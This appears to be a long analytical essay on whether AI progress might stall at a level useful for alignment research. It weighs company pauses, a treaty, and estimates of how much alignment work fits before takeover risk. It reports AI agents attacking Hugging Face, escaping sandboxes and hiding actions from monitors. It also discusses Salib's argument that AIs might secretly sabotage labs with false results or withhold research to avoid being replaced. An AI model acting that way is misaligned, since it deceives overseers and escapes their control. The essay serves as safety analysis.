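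The same figures give a rough estimate of how fast AI would improve if companies couldn't get any more chips. Tripling software efficiency each year adds about 7 points a year to the index (6.5 × ln 3). Up to 2024, the computing power used for training grew four- to fivefold a year, which added another 9 or 10 points. Without that growth, progress would drop to less than half its speed, and probably further once companies lacked the computing power for experiments, but AI would still improve by several points a year.

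Any acceleration may also be uneven. The loop only requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would mostly affect crisp tasks, such as coding and mathematics. AI's lead in hacking over research judgement could then grow.

### Whether AI would stay near human level

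In the story of the six quiet years, the best AI stays at roughly the level of a good research engineer. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to get stuck for long around the level of the best human scientists and engineers. Once people have automated a mental task, computers have usually gone on to do it far better than any human. In the board game Go, AI took a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Another program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and was far better than every human after three days.

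MIRI also sees nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution couldn't easily give humans larger brains, because they would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. But a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. People can also redesign software quickly, and so could an AI working on itself.

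These are good reasons to think that AI can far exceed human ability. They are weaker evidence about how soon it will, because most of them concern how much room for improvement there is beyond human level. Go is also an unusually easy case, because a program can play against itself millions of times and always find out who won. Nobody can score an open research question that way. The agents in the Kirgis study ran experiments quickly but chose poor ones.

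The local-maximum scenario requires AI progress to stall somewhere between U and T, not necessarily at human level. MIRI expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of skills, some far above human level and some far below. So its argument counts against a plateau at one particular level, and would rule out the scenario only if the range between U and T were very narrow or if nothing could hold AI back within it.

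### A new method after the plateau

Progress in language models might slow near human level for a reason that didn't apply to Go programs. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which takes them quickly to what humans already know but leaves no clear way to get much further. He believes that they will never become superintelligent, however much extra training and software developers add, and that they won't, for example, found a company without human help and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. He doesn't defend this belief in the essay, and says people will find out fairly soon.

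A plateau doesn't reassure Byrnes, because he expects a different kind of AI to end it. Human brains show that a much better learning method exists. Evolution shaped their basic design for life on the savannah, yet the same design let people invent computers and rockets. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, so he thinks the method must be fairly simple, though nobody has found it yet. He guesses that an AI using it could learn to think at human level and speed on about one gaming graphics card.

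Once such an AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects researchers to need only about 0 to 30 person-years of work to turn it into superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks it would take at most two calendar years, and that a single training run might be enough. The new AI couldn't reach human level by copying human text, so it would have to learn things for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Bringing such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more.

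This would happen even if r were well below 1. In the growth model, progress is fast because the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. In Byrnes's account, it is fast because the problems aren't very hard once someone has the right idea, so a few people could do the work without much help from AI.

He considers the objection that progress would still be gradual because, before the AI reached human level, developers would use its speed and large numbers of copies to make up for its other weaknesses. He answers that gradual progress needs an obstacle that takes a long time to remove, one that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. For language models, the obvious candidate is limited computing power for experiments, which is why Ho and Whitfill divide by three. That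 obstacle would mostly disappear if the new method really ran on a graphics card.

Another objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in technologies that could make people rich. But they do happen, and he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. The brain is good evidence that a better method exists, but much weaker evidence that researchers could perfect it in 30 person-years, because even a simple design can take many failed attempts to get right. His numbers are guesses, as he acknowledges.

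If Byrnes is right, a plateau in language models would be a local maximum, and it might last a long time, since he thinks human-level AI of the new kind is probably 5 to 25 years away. But the new AIs would have almost no time to help with alignment. He expects that by the time they could contribute much to the research, they could easily invent superintelligence, which would take them less work than alignment. People would have to do the research beforehand, with whatever help language models could give. Byrnes expects that help to remain comparable to a search engine or a programming tool. The agents that devised and tested their own alignment methods in 2026 already do more than that, at least when people give them a score to aim for.

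Language models might also shorten the plateau. Byrnes doubts that they will find the new method themselves, but Cunningham and colleagues think an AI that was only trying to improve benchmark scores could come across a much more efficient way of learning, one that let AIs keep learning while in use. A company with fifty thousand AI researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about five hours, if it could divide the work up and didn't have to wait for experiments. The same AIs that make the plateau useful for alignment could therefore also end it, if the company had some of them look for a better kind of AI.

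## Choosing to stay at a useful level

If nothing else stops AI progress inside the useful window, people will have to stop it there on purpose, through capability restraint. One company can decide to wait, for example by not having its AIs look for a better kind of AI that they might discover. Several companies can also agree to wait together, or governments can impose a limit on everyone.

### When to hold

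If people will accept only a limited delay, Carlsmith suggests using it inside the window. A pause before the window would give researchers time but little help from AI, and during a pause after it, they would have to work with AIs that could already disempower humanity.

Suppose AI would normally pass through the window in four months, but people can keep it there for one year. The table shows how much alignment research they would get done, measured in the years it would take researchers without AI.

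| Research speed inside the window | No hold | One-year hold before the window | One-year hold inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × normal | 4 months | 1 year 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 3 × normal | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 × normal | 3 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months | 13 years 4 months |

If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, holding AI capabilities steady for a year when AI is useful but can't yet take control gives them nine more years' worth of research than a one-year hold before AI becomes useful. If AI doesn't speed them up, the timing of the hold makes no difference to how much research they get done.

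Carlsmith isn't sure that the amount of restraint is fixed. An early pause might make a later one easier, because people would have practised negotiating it, built some of the inspection system and got used to the idea. But the practice would have to help a lot. If research runs at ten times normal speed inside the window, a year's pause there produces ten years of research. A year's pause before the window produces only one, and people would need a second pause of nearly 11 months inside the window to make up the other nine. At three times normal speed, the second pause would need to last eight months.

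He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to develop AI as fast as possible and stop just before it becomes too dangerous. Developers may stop too late, and racing makes it harder to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic gave people another reason for distrust by dropping its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may well be right, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the commitment.

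### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on August 7 it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

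Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any work where the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

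Much of the effort went into security. OpenAI isolated its systems better, restricted their internet access and monitored them more closely. It also applied its alignment methods at more stages of training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was giving more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, while many other Astra workloads waited. Carlsmith's plan requires this order, but OpenAI didn't say how much computing power alignment research gained.

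The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% (1/1.2) for the work itself, so the monitoring slows research a little even after a pause ends.

In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of what a few weeks' pause can achieve.

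The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. Alignment researchers who relied on those models presumably went 11 days without their best assistants. Even at ten times normal speed, they would have done less than four months' worth of research in that time.

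OpenAI used this pause to strengthen its defences, partly with AI labour. Teams of agents tried to break out of its restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws. Here AI helped to raise the takeover threshold during a hold, but this work did not make the models better aligned.

The repairs may have been incomplete. In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

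In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A company can still use a model for research after shelving its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running in an internal OpenAI test.

### Anthropic's partial pauses

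Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In July the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests, and in August AISI reported a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring them) for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained on hold.

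An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the training pauses gave the company time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security. That reorganisation began in April, so the July incidents didn't cause it. Product teams stopped work on most new features until they met set security criteria, and most teams had met them by early summer.

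Another step in April came closer to a pause for alignment. Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. So it froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and put those back only after fixing them. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test system and attacked other companies' computers, while models from Anthropic's normal training did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that spending a month cleaning up training can be useful alignment work.

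It is harder to know when to end a pause than to start one. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks hadn't detected misalignment as severe as its models showed in these incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but a company that resumes training because a model passes its tests may resume too early.

### Rivals, secrecy and cost

None of these pauses stopped AI progress. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic itself says that some of its senior leaders and many employees signed the letter, which called for more coordination.

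In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators can help show whether a company is keeping to a limit, but they don't set the limit.

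Outsiders currently depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, since the pauses differed in scope, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want better information.

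Waiting also costs money. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that pauses keeps paying for its chips and staff, and it can lose customers to competitors that don't. The companies probably find it easier to pause for a specific security failure, which they can fix and announce as fixed, than for an alignment problem that might take years to solve.

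Some evidence supports Carlsmith's idea that restraint gets easier with practice. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking a compromised system offline. In September, it kept its most capable models out of normal use for 11 days after an incident that seems to have done much less damage. But OpenAI lost little of its lead in those 11 days, and it might lose all of it in a year-long pause.

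### A treaty that stops earlier

A country has the same problem as a company. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025). If only China joined the pause, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes an agreement that the United States and China would lead and eventually extend to every country.

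The agreement would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so developers couldn't train another model on that scale. People could still use current AI systems that are safe.

Inspectors can check this limit because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The coalition would track chips from the factory onwards and station inspectors where companies use them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to assemble more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small hidden cluster could still break the rules, but only slowly. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower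 limit in about a week and the upper one in two years.

Limiting chips wouldn't be enough, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, since a few people with an idea are much harder to find than a data centre. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could run on a gaming graphics card, inspectors might not find a project to build one until it had succeeded.

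Scher and colleagues want to stop AI progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because such a system could set off a rapid rise in capability that people couldn't control. They would keep the agreement in force until people could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Someone who expects AI to automate alignment research might think this excessive, because at ten times normal speed, the six months that the United States could gain by itself would yield five years' worth of research. But Scher and colleagues also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels where humanity couldn't recover from a failure, so a short burst of research on weaker systems might miss those problems.

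Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, even if AI can do alignment research. But he thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI labour now, partly because he doubts that people can sustain a long global pause. If alignment needs 30 years of research at normal speed, AI that sped it up tenfold would cut that to three. Without that help, a treaty to pause AI might have to survive 30 years of elections, wars and changes of leadership.

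Scher and colleagues would answer that this assumes there is a useful window. Models that existed when a treaty began could also still help with research under it, and by late 2026 they could already run alignment experiments. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes stopping much later than Scher and colleagues do, with AI that outperforms top experts. That AI would be more helpful, but the margin of safety would be much smaller.

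Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement. The agreement would also give up America's lead, sacrifice some benefits of AI, let inspectors see sensitive information and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Waiting makes it harder to enforce, because developers may learn to build dangerous AI with fewer chips.

### An AI that holds back

AI itself might cause a plateau. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to build a better one would usually have good reason not to, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten its creator, whether human or AI.

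An AI might not trust its successor. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips gives its successor a copy of its own scoring rule. If the rule counts only the clips that each AI makes itself, the first AI has built a competitor. It could instead give both AIs a shared score, but an AI can learn to value something that only accompanied a high score during training. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because that is how it made clips. The successor may find that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would then score higher, but the first AI would see it as a failure.

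Researchers saw a simple version of this when they trained an AI to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. It learned to collect every key it could, and when they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. An AI that wanted to pass on its real goals would first have to find them among billions of parameters, and human researchers don't know how to do that either.

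Salib expects an AI to gain three abilities in this order: seeing the danger of a misaligned successor, building a more capable AI, and aligning it. His reason is that most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would refuse to build a successor until it knew how to align one. If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, an AI could improve itself without fear, but humans would probably have solved alignment as well. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

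Such a plateau would give people time, but they would be competing with the AIs to solve alignment. Salib expects humans and AIs to find alignment about equally hard, and the AIs would want to align their successors to themselves. If a company used those AIs for alignment research, people could then use the resulting methods to align AI. The AIs would have reason to do the research well but withhold the best results from people.

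The plateau also depends on what developers do. Salib concedes that humans might waste the opportunity by pushing AI past human level themselves. He thinks they could do this even by running millions of human-level AIs and letting them coordinate freely, which is close to what AI companies hope to do. If developers are going to build a successor anyway, an AI gains little by refusing to help. Suppose a successor built without its help has a 1% chance of sharing its goals, and one built with its help has a 10% chance. The AI has reason to help, even though the successor probably won't share its goals. Open refusal would also reveal that the AI had goals of its own, and developers could retrain or replace it.

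AIs already help improve models more capable than themselves, as the agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This counts only slightly against Salib's argument, which is about AIs that want to protect lasting goals. An agent that only wants to finish its task has no such goals.

Salib also considers whether AIs could stop developers. A few of them might cooperate to corrupt data, insert bugs, damage hardware or mislead researchers with false results. They would have an extra motive because people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. Salib suggests that such sabotage might save humans from building a superintelligence that destroys them. But AIs that could secretly hold back every laboratory in the world would already have taken much of the control that humanity is trying to keep. To outsiders, the sabotage might look like an ordinary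 technical plateau.

An AI can also seek control without becoming more capable. Salib warns that AIs might hack, deceive people or control weapons without improving themselves. An AI that feared its successors would have a reason to act before people built them. It could also try to delay its successors and wait, because the takeover threshold would fall as people came to depend on it.

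## How much alignment work fits into the time available

A pause of eleven days or a year is long enough only if the necessary alignment research can be done in that time. Carlsmith writes mostly about whether AI can do this research safely, but in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* he named another key question, whether people could then do enough of it. An earlier essay, *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, makes the hopeful case that current alignment methods, even if they don't work on much stronger AI, might let people use AI to vastly increase the labour spent on the problem before any AI is able and motivated to take over. How much labour is enough depends on how hard the alignment problem is and on how much the same AIs are doing to make AI more capable.

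### Two amounts of research

Suppose a company's best AI is at capability level X and is safe to use. Let C be the amount of research the company needs to reach a higher level, Y, and let A be the amount it needs to make AI at level Y safe, given that level X already is. If the company puts a share s of its researchers on safety and the rest on capability, and all of them are equally productive, the alignment work is ready in time when

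$$\frac{A}{s} \le \frac{C}{1-s}, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{A}{C} \le \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A can be at most a nineteenth of C if 5% of the researchers work on safety, and can equal C if half of them do.

The researchers' speed doesn't appear in the formula. If AI makes everyone ten times as fast, the company reaches Y and finishes the alignment work in a tenth of the time. This partly answers the fear that automated AI research will leave no time for alignment, but a company whose alignment work was going to be late will still be late. To change the result, AI has to speed up safety research more than capability research, or the company has to give safety a larger share.

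Greenblatt thinks AI might speed up safety research more than capability research, because a chip shortage could hold back capability research more. Companies also get some of their progress by buying chips, which takes time however fast the researchers work.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In late 2025, Greenblatt tried to quantify the problem. He assumed that a company always spends 5% of its resources on preventing takeover, in addition to commercially worthwhile safety work such as stopping models from cheating in training, and that it never slows down for long to let safety work catch up. Before handoff, people have to align a deferable AI, which is just capable enough to do all safety work in their place. After handoff, that AI has to keep its successors aligned while the other 95% of resources go into making them more capable.

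He supposed that deferable AI arrives in five years. In his scenario, safety research runs at roughly its normal speed for the first three years. AI makes it 2.5 times as fast on average in the fourth year, and four times as fast in the fifth, when AI is better than humans at coding. That gives 3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5 years' worth of research at the normal speed.

The research has to prevent the deferable AI from scheming, which Greenblatt considered 40% likely if nobody did anything about it. For simplicity, he counted scheming as an immediate loss, because the company would have to hand over quickly. The research also has to make the AI fit for handoff, since even an AI that isn't scheming might, for example, have poor judgement or do bad work when nobody can check it. The company might also never make a serious attempt at a handoff.

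| | Safety work directed well | Safety work directed as he expects |
|---|---|---|
| The deferable AI is scheming | 15% | 25% |
| Handoff fails for another reason | 20% | 60% |
| Total risk, as he gave it | 25% | 70% |
| Total risk, multiplied out | 32% | 70% |

The total risk in the last row is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each failure. In the left-hand column, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the risk is 32%, somewhat higher than Greenblatt's figure. In the right-hand column, 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, so the risk is 70%. Greenblatt later added that the 60% in this column was too pessimistic, but didn't replace it. If it were 40%, the column's total would be 55%.

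The company spends 5% in both columns, but on Greenblatt's numbers, spending it badly more than doubles the risk. He thought current safety research wasn't very well aimed at making a handoff safe, though he expected that to improve. He also thought the 70% overstated the danger, because people might slow down or follow some plan other than handoff.

For the period after handoff, he guessed that the AIs would need the equivalent of 20 years of research by more than 100,000 agents working in parallel to find an alignment method that kept working as AI improved. AI would take over unless they finished before the best AI was three standard deviations (presumably of human ability) more capable than the first deferable AI.

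At 40 times human speed, 20 years of research takes half a year. Greenblatt thought there was about a 65% chance that AI would gain the three standard deviations within that time, so the AIs would probably be too late. But they would get better at research as they worked. He treated AIs one standard deviation above the first ones as three times as fast, and those two standard deviations above as ten times as fast, after allowing for a shortage of computing power. He concluded that the AIs would succeed if they had more than about 0.05 years, or 18 days.

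That figure is too low on his own assumptions. If AI improves steadily, it spends a third of the period at each speed, so the average speed is

$$\frac{40+120+400}{3} \approx 187,$$

and 20 years of research takes 20/187 ≈ 0.11 years, or 39 days. The AIs would finish in 0.05 years only if they worked at 400 times human speed from the first day.

The mistake hardly affects Greenblatt's conclusion, because 39 days is still far less than half a year. He put the chance that aligned deferable AI would keep up at about 80%. Combining this with the multiplied-out risks in the table gives a 54% chance of getting through both stages with well-directed safety work, and a 24% chance with the kind of safety work he expects.

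But a weakness of the plan is that about 14 of the 20 years' worth of research would come in the last 13 days, from AIs two standard deviations beyond the first deferable AI. Those AIs would have to be aligned too, and their predecessors would have had only 26 days to ensure that.

Greenblatt called his modelling badly oversimplified and said he had just picked some numbers to see how things worked out. He also said thinking about examples had made him more worried that even well-aligned AIs might not improve alignment methods fast enough.

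### How much the answer can move

Earlier in the same discussion, Greenblatt had mentioned a million AIs working for 100 years each. A critic pointed out that this was ten times as many AIs working for five times as long, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work out of AI without slowing down. Greenblatt explained that the larger amount was an example of research that would take humanity far beyond its current understanding of alignment. The smaller amount, 100,000 AIs working for 20 years each, was closer to his best guess at what would remove most of the risk. The critic still disagreed, but found the smaller amount much less implausible.

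Greenblatt also said that factors of five and ten were within his margin of error. If the AIs need five times as many serial years, 100 instead of 20, the same calculation gives 100/187 ≈ 0.54 years. He guesses there is at least a 65% chance that AI has gained the three standard deviations by then, which would make failure more likely than success.

Another commenter thought Greenblatt was far too pessimistic about handoffs to AIs that aren't scheming. The commenter argued that capability research would by then also require good judgement on tasks that are hard to check, so companies would have developed it anyway. Greenblatt replied that capability researchers get much better feedback on whether their work succeeds, and that a large society of AIs might drift in a way that ruined its safety work but not its ability to improve AI.

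The commenter saw no reason why such drift would affect safety research more often than capability research, but Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on that. If safety research alone goes wrong in 10% of cases, those cases are dangerous even if capability research alone goes wrong in another 10%. Greenblatt and the commenter also disagreed about how much safety research depends on catching real schemers, which try to avoid detection. The commenter thought researchers could make a lot of progress without real schemers, for example by testing AI control on models trained to be malicious.

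Another objection is that progress in capability and alignment is linked. If researchers can learn little about large models from small experiments, both will probably advance slowly. Slow capability progress would then give people more time in the cases where alignment takes longer.

Suppose fast progress leaves time for 10 years' worth of alignment research and slow progress for 100, and that each is equally likely. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to need 5 years' worth or 50. If the pace of progress and the difficulty of alignment are unrelated, people fail only when progress is fast and alignment is hard, a 25% chance. If they are linked, so that slow progress always comes with hard alignment and fast progress with easy alignment, people never fail. But if alignment needs 20 or 200 years' worth, the same link reduces their chance of success from 25% to zero. In both cases,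 the link makes the likelier outcome more likely.

Greenblatt mostly agreed that the two were linked, but he mentioned an exception. If intelligence has a simple core that somebody could discover, as Byrnes believes, AI progress could be very fast and alignment very hard.

### Research that extra workers can't shorten

Greenblatt counted serial years because some research can't begin until other research has finished. Nate Soares uses a toy example to show why this matters. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four strands of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't speed up a strand. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, because the strands can't be finished in 24 years, even if all 900 person-years of divisible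 work get done in return.

Soares was responding to researchers who advance AI capability because they expect it to lead to more alignment research. He thinks they lose time, which is hard to make up, in exchange for a kind of labour that is easy to add. Observing how AI models behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, but theoretical work is harder to divide because a field may have to spend years building on a slightly wrong idea before anyone knows enough to replace it. If alignment needs that to happen three times, Soares doubts that five years would be enough, however large the field.

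However, unlike 40 extra people, an AI that thinks 40 times as fast as a person could finish a 25-year strand in 7.5 months, and four such AIs could work on the four strands at the same time. Soares's 25 years is also close to the 20 that Greenblatt assumed, and using it in Greenblatt's calculation raises the time needed from 39 days to 49. The serial-time argument is therefore a strong objection to hiring more people at the last minute, but a weaker one to using very fast AI.

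The conversion works only if the AI can do the thinking and nothing else limits the speed of the work. Part of a 25-year strand may be spent waiting for experiments to finish or for people to review the results. As AI speeds up the rest, this waiting soon takes up most of the time (Amdahl's law).

| Part of the strand that stays at normal speed | Time with AI 40 times as fast | Time with AI 400 times as fast |
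|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 months | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 3.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 12.8 years | 12.5 years |

If people have to spend even a tenth of the strand reviewing work at their own speed, making the AI ten times faster saves only six months. After a handoff, people no longer review the work, so experiments are the main thing slowing the AIs down. A company can therefore do research much faster if it stops checking the work, which would be tempting in a race.

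Experiments hold up capability research as well. They help alignment in the race between the two only if they delay capability research more.

### Which research AI speeds up more

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capability research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. Its author scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgement with ratings from three AI models. Higher scores mean AI should speed up the area more easily. The capability areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on new insights and progress is very hard to recognize.

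Safety research averaged 3.4 for the quality of its feedback, against 7.5 for capability research. But it scored higher for being limited by labour instead of chips, with 8.1 against 4.5. These two factors had equal weight. Doubling the weight of the labour-or-chips factor would nearly equalise the overall averages, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capability.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows capability research, and Eth and Davidson disagree with Ho and Whitfill on the same question. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns readers not to give it much weight. The forecast leaves out how easily people can divide up each kind of work.

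One proposal is for companies to use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve AI. If safety normally gets 5% of a company's AI labour, a month with all of it would provide as much labour as 20 ordinary months. This would add only one month of serial time, but an AI thinking at 40 times human speed could do more than three years of human thinking in that month. A rival that skipped the month would gain a month's lead in capability.

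### Who gets the AI researchers

Michael Dickens, the critic who found alignment bootstrapping at the centre of several companies' plans, doubts that the companies will carry it out. They put only a small percentage of their many human researchers on alignment, and he expects them to use human-level AIs the same way. A company that says it must advance capability to stay competitive will still have a rival a few months behind when it builds human-level AI, so it can keep giving the same reason until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

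A company could answer that today's AI isn't very dangerous and that it will change its priorities once the danger is close. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were already putting safety first.

Greenblatt thought the plan could succeed even if the share of AI labour spent on alignment stayed at about 5%, which he accepted might happen. As the AIs get better, 5% of their labour produces more alignment research, and that could be enough if alignment is much easier than the capability research it has to keep up with. He still thought that a larger share would raise the chance of success, and that halting capability research for a few years once AIs reach roughly human level would improve the situation enormously, though he considered such a halt unlikely.

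Dickens argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that even a developer that knew how to align a superintelligence might not take the time, because a competitor could build one first. The title refers to a chart by Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment with past achievements. A commenter read the chart as measuring total effort, roughly in person-hours. If that reading is right, even a problem the chart rates as easy could take longer than a company in a race was willing to wait.

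In September 2026, Anthropic published some evidence about the shares in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work got about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. For research done by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on human expertise.

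The 6% is close to the share Greenblatt assumed. The 12% is slight evidence against Dickens's prediction, because safety got a larger share of the AI's own research than of research as a whole. Under the formula, a 12% share would allow alignment work to be about 14% as large as capability work, up from 6% with the lower share. But Dickens's broader point still holds, since about 88% of the computing power for the AI's own research went to work other than safety. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down, which suggests that competition affects the share.

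These figures cover one week at one company and are Anthropic's own count. Five days earlier, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He was including public information and work on regulation, so the 6% doesn't contradict him, but his phrase is little guide to the amount of research.

A company can also spend heavily on safety without doing much alignment research. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, uses a lot of computing power and can make a takeover harder, but it doesn't produce methods for aligning the next system.

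Figures on staff are even vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced steps to strengthen safety before Anthropic trained its next generation of models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, so this is evidence that a company will sometimes move capability researchers to safety before an incident forces it to. But the announcement doesn't separate alignment researchers from security engineers.

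Publications don't reliably show how much of a company's research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify the titles of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with the other two, because a list of papers isn't equivalent to the posts on a company's website. A company may also publish its safety research while keeping capability research secret, which would make safety's share look larger than it is.

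### Where more safety labour could come from

Rules could also set the shares. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their computing power and move some of it away from capability research. In their example, the policy cuts capability research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, with 51% serving customers. If capability progress were proportional to that computing power, it would slow to less than a third of its speed, so a four-month useful window would last about 13 months.

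Companies would have a strong incentive to disguise capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand that, but they argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An auditor could still detect a large cut in capability research with an error of that size, but would have more trouble checking whether safety's share had risen from 6% to 12%.

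A company could instead take computing power from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research and does most of the extra research early, the chance of catastrophe in the main version of the model falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

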